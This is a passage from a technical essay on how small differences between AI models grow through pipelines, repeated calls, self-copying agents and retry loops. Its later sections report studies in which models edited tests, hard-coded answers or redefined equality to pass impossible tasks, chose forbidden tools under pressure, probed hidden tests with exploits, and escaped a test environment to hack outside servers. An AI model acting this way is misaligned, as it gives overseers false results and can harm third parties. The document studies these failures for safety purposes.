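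This is consistent with the substitution bound of Han and colleagues, in which later stages of a pipeline can multiply a difference, because their bound uses Kantorovich distance. Under that distance, two plans that differ by one word might be 0.01 apart, and the next stage might turn them into completely different programs. Total variation distance already counts the two plans as completely different, so the next stage can't increase the distance between them.

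### From parts to whole and back

Take a pipeline in which one model writes code and a second model translates it into another programming language. The firm replaces the first model, A, with B, at a distance of 0.001. It also replaces the translator with one that is at most 0.004 away on any program. The distance between the old and new pipelines is then at most

1 − 0.999 × 0.996 = 0.004996.

Adding the two distances gives 0.005, which is close enough for most purposes. The error would matter more for distances of 0.3 and 0.4, where the bound is 0.58 and the sum is 0.7. If the old pipeline delivered a bad program in 2% of jobs, the new one does so in at most 2.5%. This holds for any definition of a bad program that depends only on the final output.

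The firm can use the same formula to turn a limit on the whole pipeline's distance into limits for each stage. If the overall limit is 0.01 and replacing A with B adds a distance of 0.001 at that stage, the new translator can be up to 0.009/0.999, or about 0.00901, away from the old one. If the firm hasn't chosen either replacement yet, it could allow each stage a distance of 1 − √0.99, or about 0.00501.

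Bounds can also be nested. A router might send some jobs to the pipeline and the rest to a single model. If the firm replaces that model with one 0.002 away, the distance for the whole service is at most the larger of 0.004996 and 0.002. If the router is a language model and the firm replaces it too, it becomes the first stage of a longer pipeline, and the bound has to include its distance.

Gebler and colleagues apply this method to a protocol that a remote control uses to send data to a television. Each item is lost with probability p, and each acknowledgement with probability q. The remote control resends the item if it receives no acknowledgement. For one item, the distance between this lossy channel and a perfect one is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), the chance that the item needs a retry.

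A stream of 20 items behaves like a pipeline with 20 stages. To keep the whole transmission within 0.01052 of a perfect one, the distance per item can be at most

1 − (1 − 0.01052)^(1/20) ≈ 0.00053.

Loss rates of 0.02% for data and 0.032% for acknowledgements satisfy this. They give about 0.00052 per item and 0.0103 for all 20. An engineer can therefore test one channel on one item and give a guarantee for the whole stream, provided the channel works equally well for every item.

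### What the bounds depend on

A part's distance has to hold for every input that the rest of the system may send it. The bisimulation distance that Gebler and colleagues use meets this requirement because it takes the worst available action at every step, but a test average does not. Suppose two translators differ completely on programs that use one unusual library, which is rare in the tests, and are identical on all others. If the model that writes the code uses that library in 30% of its programs, replacing one translator with the other can change the pipeline's output distribution by 0.3.

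If a pipeline runs in one direction, the firm can bound the change without testing every possible input. It can record what the old first stage sends to the second, run both versions of the second stage on those inputs, and average the distances between the two versions. Replacing only the second stage changes the whole pipeline by at most this average. Replacing the first stage afterwards adds at most d₁, because both first stages then feed the same second stage. The total change is therefore at most d₁ plus the average. The firm still has to estimate the distances, but only on inputs that its own system produces.

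The distance must also cover everything that one part passes to another. The translator receives whole programs, so the firm learns nothing about the pipeline from a distance based only on test results.

The bound can be larger than the actual distance when the surrounding system hides a difference between components. Gebler and Tini (2014), in *Fixed-point Characterization of Compositionality Properties of Probabilistic Processes Combinators*, give an example with two components at distance 0.1 that differ only in whether they can perform an action b as their second move. Each runs alongside a partner that must join in every action and never performs b, so the two combined systems are at distance 0, although the bound allows 0.1. Gebler and colleagues suggest measuring distance relative to a particular context, which would give tighter bounds, but they leave the details to future work. A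 firm using such a distance would have to measure it again whenever it changed the context.

Finally, the table assumes that the system uses each part once. Gebler and Tini show how much depends on this by counting how many copies of a part a system starts as it runs. They compare a machine that performs an action twice with one that stops after the first action 10% of the time. These machines are at distance 0.1. If a system runs two copies of the same machine side by side, the distance between the wholes is

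1 − (1 − 0.1)² = 0.19.

This is consistent with the table, which treats the two copies as two parts and allows up to 0.1 + 0.1. But someone who replaces one model in a configuration file may think of it as one change with a distance of 0.1. As an operator on a single part, "run two copies" is Lipschitz continuous with K = 2, but it is not non-expansive.

Copies that run only some of the time add less to the distance. If a system starts two copies half the time and none otherwise, the distance is 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, slightly less than for a single copy that always runs.

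Counting copies of a component can also miss a use of it. In another of Gebler and Tini's examples, the system follows a component's first move and then only checks whether the component could make another. It keeps no copy running after that, so a simple count gives 0, yet the distance between the combined systems is still 0.1. A supervisor program that only checks whether an agent still responds should therefore be counted as using the agent. Loops make the count harder to limit, and Deng and colleagues exclude recursion from their non-expansive operators because it can turn a distance of 1/6 into 1/3.

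## How far can a difference grow when the model is called many times?

Running two copies of a component can double a small difference, and an agent may call its model thousands of times in one job. Suppose two models, A and B, are within total variation distance δ on every input. Then for every context C that makes at most N calls,

TV(C[A], C[B]) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^N ≤ Nδ.

The same bound applies whether the context sends all N prompts at once or is adaptive, meaning that each prompt can depend on earlier answers, as when an agent reads an error message and asks for a fix.

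### Coupling the calls one after another

We can prove the bound by running C[A] and C[B] side by side, with the same random numbers for everything except the models' outputs. Both contexts start in the same state, so they send the same first prompt. The two models' outputs for that prompt can be coupled so that they match with probability at least 1 − δ. If they match, the contexts remain in the same state and send the same second prompt, and the argument repeats.

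All N outputs therefore match with probability at least (1 − δ)^N, and if they do, the final results match too. The first inequality follows because the total variation distance is at most the probability of disagreement under any coupling. The second holds because the probability that at least one of N events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

The proof counts the whole run as different after the first mismatch, even if the two contexts would have ended up with the same result. It also assumes that each call starts fresh, so any state a model keeps between calls has to count as part of its input. For example, a model that flips a fair coin on every call and one that flips a fair coin once and repeats the result on every later call are at distance 0 on any single call, but at distance ½ over two calls.

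### Contexts that reach the bound

Models A and B from the running example reach the bound. Suppose a context gives the easy task to its model N times and puts every program that passes the tests into a product. With model A, the product never contains unsafe code. With model B, it contains some with probability 1 − 0.999^N, the most that a distance of 0.001 allows. This is a real difference between the two products even if nobody at the firm recognises the unsafe program.

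| Calls | Bound for δ = 0.001 | Bound for δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 63.2% |

The simpler bound Nδ is accurate while it is small. With δ = 0.001, it gives 10% instead of 9.5% at 100 calls, but 100% at 1,000 calls, which is no limit. The chance of at least one unsafe program passes 50% at 693 calls and 99% at 4,603.

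Under this formula, δ must be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.00001, to keep a job of 1,000 calls within 1% of the old system.

Most pairs of models stay below the bound, because they produce the same kinds of output and differ only in how often they produce each kind. The two models that pass a test with probability 0.30 and 0.31, for example, have δ = 0.01. A context can call its model N times and count the passes, but the counts vary considerably by chance. By the normal approximation, the distance between the two distributions of counts is about 9% after 100 calls, while the bound allows 63%. The distance grows to about 27% after 1,000 calls and 72% after 10,000.

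The average gap between the two counts grows in proportion to N, while the random variation in each count grows only as √N. Telling two such models apart therefore takes on the order of 1/δ² calls. When one model can do something that the other never does, about 1/δ calls are enough. A new kind of misbehaviour therefore shows up in a large system much sooner than an equally large shift in the frequency of common outputs.

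### When the number of calls varies

Many agents have no fixed number of calls, because they stop when the job is done. A retry loop is the simplest case. The bound then becomes

TV(C[A], C[B]) ≤ δ × E[N],

where E[N] is the average number of calls that C[A] makes.

The proof uses the same coupling and is based on the first call on which the two runs disagree. Before that call, both runs match an ordinary run of C[A], so the chance that they reach a kth call without disagreeing is at most P(N ≥ k), where N is the number of calls C[A] makes. If they reach it, the models disagree on that call with probability at most δ. Summing over all k, the chance that the runs ever disagree is at most δ(P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + …), which is δ times the average number of calls C[A] makes.

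The argument also works with the average number of calls made by C[B], so a firm can use whichever average is smaller. It can get the old system's average from its logs before running the new model. If jobs have averaged 40 calls and δ is 0.001, replacing the model changes the distribution of results by at most 4%, even if the new model needs 60 calls per job.

The distance also doesn't have to be the same for every prompt. Instead of using δ × E[N], the firm can add up the distances between the models at each prompt in a job, then average this total over the old system's jobs. If the two models are identical except on database queries, where they are 0.02 apart, and an average job contains two such queries, the bound is again 4%. This extends the earlier method, which recorded a pipeline's inputs, to systems where each output affects the next prompt.

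A few very long jobs can make the average misleading. If 99% of jobs take 10 calls and 1% get stuck and take 10,000, the average is about 110, and the bound is 11%. But a job can only go wrong once for the purposes of total variation, so the stuck jobs can't contribute more than 1%. For any cut-off m, the same coupling gives

TV(C[A], C[B]) ≤ δ × E[min(N, m)] + P(N > m).

With m = 10 this is 0.01 + 0.01, or 2%.

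### Repetition in process calculi

Gebler and colleagues reach similar results in a different way, using their bounds for pipelines and parallel agents to study operators that repeat a component. A process repeated N times is a pipeline of N identical stages, so applying the pipeline bound repeatedly gives a bound for the whole process. Without discounting, this bound is 1 − (1 − d)^N, where d is the component's distance. This is the same formula as for N calls, with d in place of δ.

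The table shows their results for d strictly between 0 and 1, where K is again the Lipschitz constant.

| Operator | Software pattern | Bound, no discounting | K, no discounting | K, discount factor λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite iteration | The same stage N times in a row | 1 − (1 − d)^N | N | at most N |
| Finite replication | N copies, each at its own pace | 1 − (1 − d)^N | N | at most N |
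| Probabilistic replication | Copies added until a random stop, with probability p each time | d/(p + d − pd) | 1/p | 1/(1 − (1 − p)λ²) |
| Infinite iteration | A service that repeats one task forever | 1 | none | 1/(1 − λ) |
| Infinite replication | An unlimited number of copies | 1 | none | 1/(1 − λ²) |

None of these operators is non-expansive if it makes at least two copies. All the bounds are tight.

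The bound for a varying number of calls covers probabilistic replication. If the system stops adding copies with probability p each time, it makes 1/p copies on average, which is also the Lipschitz constant. With p = 0.1 and a distance of d = 0.001, the formula gives 0.0099, slightly less than the 0.01 from multiplying d by the average number of copies.

When a process repeats forever without discounting, any non-zero distance gives a bound of 1. Gebler and colleagues compare a process that always completes its task with one that has a tiny probability of getting stuck each time. If both repeat forever, the second is certain to get stuck eventually. Infinite iteration isn't a continuous operator, so no degree of closeness between the components guarantees anything about the whole.

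Discounting makes the bound finite again. For infinite iteration it becomes

d/(1 − λ + d).

With d = 0.001, this is about 0.0099 for λ = 0.9 and 0.091 for λ = 0.99. A discount factor of 0.99 amounts to assuming a run lasts 100 steps on average, so the expected-calls bound gives a similar figure, 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

A service that repeats the easy task forever with model B will produce unsafe code with probability 1, whatever λ is. If the owner expects 10,000 rounds and cares about the last round as much as the first, the right figure is the undiscounted one for N = 10,000.

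A loop with an exit may still put no finite bound on how far a difference can grow. Gebler and colleagues consider a loop that can repeat one process any number of times before it moves on to another. If the environment controls when it moves on, the number of rounds is unlimited, so the loop is no better than infinite iteration. In another version, the loop chooses at random between repeating and moving on, but only when both processes can perform the next action. If only the first can, the loop is certain to repeat, so this version has the same problem. For example, an agent may have a 10% chance of finishing each round when its review tool responds, but it has no chance of finishing while the tool is down.

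### Agents that copy themselves

For the operators so far, the number of copies doesn't depend on the component. Operating systems also let a running program fork, or split into two, and each of the two can then fork again. Gebler and colleagues model this with a copy operator. Whenever the component can take either a left or a right branch, the operator runs both continuations in parallel and applies itself to each. An agent that hands its work to two sub-agents, which may do the same, works similarly.

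In their example the component chooses left or right k times and then performs a final action. A faulty version is the same except that it gets stuck before the last action with probability ε. One run of the component follows only one path, so the distance between the two versions is λᵏε. The copy operator follows every path. It ends up with 2ᵏ copies, all of which have to perform the final action, and the distance becomes

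λᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)^(2ᵏ)).

Without discounting, ten splits increase a distance of 0.001 to 0.64, and twenty increase it to almost 1. If the initial difference is small enough, a longer chain of splits always multiplies it by a larger factor, so the operator has no Lipschitz constant, with or without discounting.

With discounting, the copy operator is still uniformly continuous. Differences after the first m steps add at most λᵐ to the distance, and within those m steps the operator multiplies a distance by at most 2ᵐ. The owner can choose m large enough to make λᵐ smaller than the tolerance for the whole system, then divide the remaining tolerance by 2ᵐ to get the tolerance for the model being copied.

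Uniform continuity has little practical use here. For a tolerance of 0.01 and λ = 0.9, the best choice is m = 45, and the proof then requires the two components to be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of each other, a distance too small to confirm by testing. Limiting the number of sub-agents would help far more, because the ordinary bound for N copies would then apply again.

### Can every difference grow to 1?

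The N-call bound limits what a context can do with a fixed number of calls. Without such a limit, a context may be able to enlarge any difference until the two systems are almost completely different. Crubillé and Dal Lago (2017), in *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms*, work out when this is possible. They use a version of the λ-calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions, with an added instruction that flips a coin. (The λ in its name has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

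In this language, an observer can see only whether a program finishes or runs forever. The context distance between two programs is the largest gap in their chances of finishing that any surrounding program, or context, can produce. If a context can use the program at most once, a program that always finishes and one that finishes half the time are ½ apart, as expected. If contexts can copy the program, the distance may trivialise, which means that it is 0 or 1 for every pair of programs that can be copied, and so is no more informative than a yes-or-no test of equivalence.

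One way to use the copies is to require all of them to succeed. If one copy finishes with probability x, N copies run in sequence all finish with probability x^N. This separates a perfect program from any imperfect one, because 1^N stays at 1 while 0.999^N approaches 0 as N grows. It works less well when both programs are imperfect. For success rates of 0.99 and 0.98, the gap grows from 0.01 to about 0.25 at 69 copies, then shrinks as both programs become almost certain to fail. For success rates of 0.31 and 0.30, the gap is largest with a single copy.

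A context can also amplify a difference by running N copies of a program and requiring at least one to finish. If each copy finishes independently with probability x, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)^N, which separates a program that never finishes from one that occasionally does. The context has to run the copies in parallel, because a copy that runs forever would otherwise prevent the next one from starting. The ordinary λ-calculus can't express this, so Crubillé and Dal Lago add an instruction called parallel disjunction.

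To separate two programs that both succeed some of the time, they combine the two methods. The context runs k groups of m copies. A group succeeds if any of its copies does, and the context finishes if all the groups succeed. The probability of that is

(1 − (1 − x)^m)^k.

Now choose a threshold θ between the two programs' success rates, and let k be (1/(1 − θ))^m, rounded up. A group fails with probability (1 − x)^m, so the average number of failed groups is about

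((1 − x)/(1 − θ))^m.

As m grows, the average falls to 0 if x is above θ, because the fraction is then below 1, and grows without limit if x is below θ. With large enough groups, the context therefore almost always finishes with the better program and almost never with the worse one. Since θ can be set between any two different success rates, every non-zero distance becomes 1.

For example, suppose two programs succeed with probability 0.2 and 0.4, and θ = 0.3. With groups of 10, the context needs 36 groups, and it finishes with probability 0.017 for the worse program and 0.80 for the better one. With groups of 20, it needs 1,254 groups, and it finishes with probability less than one in a million for the worse program and 0.96 for the better one.

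That second context is very inefficient, using 25,080 copies. If every copy is sure to end in success or failure, the context can count successes instead. Running 100 copies and checking whether more than 30 succeed gives a gap of about 0.97 between the same two programs. Crubillé and Dal Lago prove that in a version of their language where every program ends, copying is enough to trivialise the distance without parallel disjunction. Their contexts also count successes, then answer "true" with a probability that depends on the count.

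A call to a language model is closer to this second case, since providers limit output length and callers can set a time limit. If two models differ on some prompt, a context that recognises the relevant outputs and makes enough calls can distinguish the models almost perfectly. For example, if their pass rates are 0.30 and 0.31, their probabilities of passing on more than 30.5% of 100,000 calls differ by more than 0.99.

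Crubillé and Dal Lago show that copying doesn't always enlarge a distance when programs may run forever and the context can run only one copy at a time. In that setting, a program that never finishes and one that finishes half the time stay exactly ½ apart. If the context never runs the program, it behaves the same with both. Once it runs the program, it never finishes in the first case, and in the second it gets past the first copy only half the time. Running later copies can lower its chance of finishing but can't raise it above ½.

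This protection disappears if the context has a time limit, because the context can then stop a copy that takes too long and try again. After ten tries, the second program has produced an answer with probability 0.999, while the first has still produced nothing.

### Why cryptography can tolerate repetition

Cryptographers also work with pairs of distributions that are close but not identical, and attackers can collect many samples. For instance, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a long one that is meant to look random. Goldreich (2001), in *Lecture Notes on Pseudorandomness*, explains why an attacker with many outputs is hardly better at telling them from random strings than an attacker with one. The argument is similar to the one for the N-call bound.

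The setting has a security parameter ℓ, such as the length of a secret key. An attacker receives samples from one of two distributions and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between the probabilities of answering 1 in the two cases. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in ℓ. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(ℓ) once ℓ is large enough. The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient attacker with one sample has a negligible advantage.

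Suppose an attacker can tell N samples of distribution X from N samples of distribution Y with advantage Δ. Goldreich's proof, known as a hybrid argument, considers mixed sequences in which the first j samples come from X and the rest from Y. Raising j from 0 to N turns a sequence drawn entirely from Y into one drawn entirely from X, replacing one sample at each step. The changes in the attacker's behaviour over these N steps add up to Δ, so at least one step must change it by Δ/N or more.

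Goldreich turns an attacker with advantage Δ on N samples into an attacker on a single sample. The new attacker puts the unknown sample at a random position in a sequence of N. It fills the earlier positions with fresh samples from X and the later ones with fresh samples from Y, then runs the original attacker on the whole sequence. Its advantage is exactly Δ/N. So if efficient attackers can get at most some small advantage from one sample, they can get at most N times that advantage from N samples.

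This is the same linear growth as in the bound Nδ for AI models, but a negligible quantity multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible. If the advantage from one sample is 2⁻¹²⁸, a billion samples raise it to at most 3 × 10⁻³⁰. Designers who want more protection can choose a longer key, which reduces the advantage by a much larger factor than it increases the number of samples an efficient attacker can collect.

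A measured distance of 0.001 between two language models is a fixed number that does not shrink as a security parameter grows. After a thousand calls, Nδ, the number of calls times the distance per call, equals 1. Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, call an advantage noticeable if it stays above 1/p(ℓ) for some polynomial p, and a constant such as 0.001 meets this definition.

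The hybrid argument also requires the new attacker to produce samples from both distributions efficiently, a condition that total variation distance doesn't need. Goldreich and Sudan show that the argument can fail without it. For any number of samples N that grows at most polynomially in ℓ, they construct a distribution that no efficient attacker can tell from uniform randomness with N samples, although N + 1 samples are enough.

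Their samples are points (x, p(x)) on a secret polynomial p of degree N. For a well-chosen p, any N points look random to an efficient attacker. N + 1 points determine p, so the attacker can work it out and check for a property that the designers gave it. The attacker's advantage then jumps from almost nothing to more than 1/3. Total variation distance doesn't jump in this way because it is already large for a single sample. It measures how well an observer with unlimited computing power could tell the samples from random ones.

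Testers of language models have limited computing power and usually run a fixed set of tests on one output at a time. They can sample from both models by calling them, so the hybrid argument applies. If no efficient test can separate single outputs of the two models by more than δ, then no efficient test of N independent outputs to the same prompt can separate the models by more than Nδ.

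## What happens when a system retries until a check passes?

A retry loop sends a task to a model, runs a checker on the output, and starts again if the checker rejects it. Coding agents work this way when they rewrite a program until its unit tests pass. The user sees only the output that passed, so a loop can return correct code from a model that usually fails, as well as unsafe code from a model that almost never produces any.

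On each try, the checker accepts an unsafe output with probability u and a correct one with probability c. Otherwise the try fails. The loop returns an unsafe output on try k if the first k − 1 tries fail and try k produces one, which has probability (1 − u − c)^(k−1) × u. Adding this up over all k gives

P(final output is unsafe) = u/(u + c).

A loop that retries until a check passes never returns a harmless failure, so harmless failures drop out of the formula. Because the loop returns only accepted outputs, the probabilities of its possible results depend only on the ratio of u to c, however small u is.

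For model B, u is 0.001 on both tasks. On the easy task, c is 0.3, so the loop returns unsafe code in 0.001/0.301, or 0.33%, of jobs. On the hard task, c is 0.0001, so the share is 0.001/0.0011, or 91%. Model A never returns unsafe code, so 0.33% and 91% are also the total variation distances between the two models' loops. The distance per call is 0.001 on both tasks.

The expected-calls bound from the previous section, δ times the average number of calls, gives the same figures. With model B, the loop takes an average of 1/0.0011, or about 909, tries on the hard task, so the bound is 0.001 × 909, or 0.909. On the easy task it takes 3.3 tries, so the bound is 0.0033. A firm that had only the old model's logs would learn less about the hard task. Model A needs an average of 10,000 tries there, which gives a bound of 10, and this rules nothing out because the distance can't exceed 1.

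### Capping the number of tries

Real loops usually give up at some point. If the loop stops after R tries, the chance of an unsafe output becomes

u/(u + c) × (1 − (1 − u − c)^R).

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts an output within R tries. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the matching formula for correct outputs, whose first factor is c/(u + c). He calls that fraction the precision ceiling, because no number of tries can raise the chance of a correct final output above it.

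| Cap on tries | Easy task: unsafe | Hard task: unsafe | Hard task: correct | Hard task: no output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 0.33% | 9.5% | 0.95% | 89.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.33% | 60.7% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| None | 0.33% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

A cap on tries makes unsafe outputs rarer only by making all outputs rarer. In every row, ten of every eleven programs that pass the hard task are unsafe. The cap also stops working if somebody restarts the loop whenever it reaches the cap, since 100 runs of a ten-try loop allow 1,000 tries.

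### Easy and hard tasks in one queue

A firm rarely knows in advance which tasks are hard. If 99% of its jobs are like the easy task and 1% are like the hard one, the average of c is about 0.297, and the formula then gives a risk of 0.34%. The true risk is 0.99 × 0.33% + 0.01 × 91%, or 1.24%, and most of the unsafe programs come from the hard jobs.

A model's average success rate can mislead about how often it succeeds with retries. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries. In the measurements, it solved 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

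In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this effect in retry loops by drawing at least 200 programs per task from models of the time on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used the benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide which accepted programs were correct. Here u is the chance that any wrong program passes the checker, whether or not it is dangerous. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. Each try on a given task was independent of the last, but the share still rose because easy tasks passed the checker within a few tries, leaving the hard ones for later attempts.

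In their theoretical model, which uses values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises quickly with each retry. 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per try, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The checker accepts a quarter of wrong programs. Wrong programs make up 16% of those accepted on the first try, 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

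Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for wrong programs. When that penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of tries was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of tries was zero.

The firm with the mixed queue can use the same reasoning to choose its cap. A job that has failed 20 times in a row has a 93% chance of being hard, up from 1% at the start. Stopping there cuts the overall risk from 1.24% to 0.35%. The firm gives up on fewer than one easy job in 1,000 and on nearly all the hard ones, which would mostly have ended in unsafe code.

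### When no honest solution exists

Some tasks have no correct solution that the checker would accept, perhaps because one of the tests is wrong. Then c = 0, so u/(u + c) is 1 for any u above 0, and every accepted output is wrong. If u is one in a million, a loop without a cap takes a million tries on average and always ends by returning a wrong output. If u is exactly 0, the same loop never returns anything. Two models can therefore differ by a tiny amount per call and still produce completely different results in an uncapped loop. With a cap of R tries, the chance of returning a wrong output is 1 − (1 − u)^R.

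For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately built such tasks by taking coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written specification. They either altered one expected answer or added a test that conflicts with another. Each method produced 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software repositories, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which uses short algorithmic problems. They instructed the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were flawed, so any pass counts as cheating.

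GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. These rates are far above the 0.001 in the running example, and they come from well-known models given instructions designed to discourage cheating.

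The same situation arises when an agent uses tools. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and an explicitly forbidden one, and told them that either would complete the task. The safe tool returned an error every time. The agent then received increasingly urgent messages pressing it for a result, and the run ended when it used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the benchmark's overall measure of how often a model chooses the forbidden tool. The score for o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, although its description still gave the same warnings. The pressure rose with the number of failures, so the headline scores don't show how much each affected the agents' choices.

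For tasks that are hard but possible, u/(u + c) rises as c falls unless u falls at least as fast in proportion. The running example keeps u fixed, but the evidence on whether u falls is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of difficult ones, and suggest that a model may need to understand a codebase even to cheat in it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that in three puzzle games with planted loopholes, cheating became more common at higher difficulty for most models and games, though each combination had only ten runs. A loophole that takes no skill to use is still available when the puzzle gets harder.

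### Improving the checker

A checker that rejects every unsafe output makes u zero, which eliminates the risk as long as c is above zero. Partial improvements help less than one might expect. If new tests catch 99% of the unsafe code that model B used to get through, the risk on the hard task falls from 91% to 9%. Reducing it to 1% requires catching 99.9%.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong patches pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. They strengthened the tests for about half of its 500 tasks, partly by writing plausible but wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. For these agents, u/(u + c) was therefore about one in five.

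*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested checkers used in training language models by giving them outputs known to be wrong. The weakest code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 once it stopped counting printed output as an answer, and none after hidden tests were added. Even if the 100 programs were a random sample, that last result would be consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to 3%. If the rate is above zero, a system working on an impossible task can still get a wrong answer accepted, given enough retries.

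Stricter checkers sometimes reject correct work too. If a new checker rejects half of the unsafe outputs and half of the correct ones, and retries are not capped, the risk of accepting an unsafe output is unchanged and the loop takes twice as long on average.

Asking several judges has a similar problem when they make the same mistakes. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of a single call, raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio of u to c got slightly worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of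 correct ones.

The checker's error rate also depends on the model. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the tests are less likely to be wrong if they come from a stronger model. Iyengar looked only at wrong programs and found that they are more likely to pass if they come from a stronger model. On HumanEval, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3.3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. A firm that replaces its model therefore has to measure its checker's error rate again, even if the tests haven't changed.

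Some pipelines rerun the check instead of the model. Automated tests can be flaky, meaning they sometimes pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that rerunning a check until it passes fills the accepted set with outputs that passed by chance. If a wrong program has a 2% chance of passing on each run, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 50 runs. The book recommends recording every attempt and rerunning the same check on the same program only when the testing environment failed.

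### Tries that affect each other

The formula assumes that tries are independent and that u and c are the same for each one. If a provider caches its responses, the same prompt returns the same text, so retrying has no effect. On the hard task, Model B would then return unsafe code in 0.1% of jobs, and nearly all its other jobs would never pass the checker.

Most agents get feedback on why the last try failed, so both probabilities can change from one try to the next. An error message can help a model fix a bug, which raises c, or show it what the test checks for, which raises u. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback instead of a single submission, the average pass rate across their models rose from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% on the conflicting versions.

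That increase is surprisingly small. Ten independent tries with a 33% chance of cheating on each would give a 98% chance of cheating at least once. Whether a model cheats seems to depend much more on the model and the task than on luck, so a model that hasn't cheated on a task usually doesn't cheat on later tries. The agents could also run commands before submitting anything, so a single submission may have followed several unsubmitted attempts.

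In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a reason u might grow with the number of failures. They had three models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and took the average difference between each model's internal activations on the two kinds of story. None of the stories involved cheating. This "task badness" signal rose when a prompt reported more failed attempts, up to about ten. In runs of Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench, it rose over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, and hardly changed in runs without cheating.

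On one task, subtracting the signal from Qwen's activations cut cheating from 97% to 39%, and on another, adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87%. But these interventions were about ten times larger than the signal's natural rise, so the signal probably accounts for only part of ordinary cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat.

If u does grow with each try, a cap on retries matters more. Suppose u, model B's chance of passing with unsafe code on the hard task, rises in equal steps from 0.1% on the first try to 1% on the tenth. Ten tries then return unsafe code 5.4% of the time, compared with 1% if u stays at 0.1%.

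Letting the agent give up reduces the risk. If it gives up with probability e on each try, the risk without a cap becomes u/(u + c + e). With e = 0.01, model B's risk on the hard task falls from 91% to 9%. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a human. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in performance on the original tasks. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

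### Harm from rejected tries

So far, a rejected output has had no consequences. But an agent may delete a file or send an email before the checker looks at its work, and discarding the output doesn't undo that. Let v be the chance that a try does lasting harm and is then rejected. Either kind of harm now counts, so the chance that a loop without a cap causes any is

(u + v)/(u + v + c).

Even with a perfect checker (u = 0), the loop does harm in a fraction v/(v + c) of jobs. If v is 0.001 and c is 0.0001, as on the hard task, that is 91% of jobs, even though every job ends with correct code. Better tests can't reduce v, because they run after a try has already done its harm. The firm has to prevent the harmful effects, for example by running each try in a sealed copy of the system and deleting the copy afterwards. The seal can also fail. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite agents that broke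 out of their test environment during a very difficult cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into another company's servers.

A rejected attempt can also leak information. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Zhong and colleagues had found that hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, though it also reduced honest performance somewhat. That protection weakens if a model can use its early submissions to discover the tests.

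### Counting a cheat as a pass

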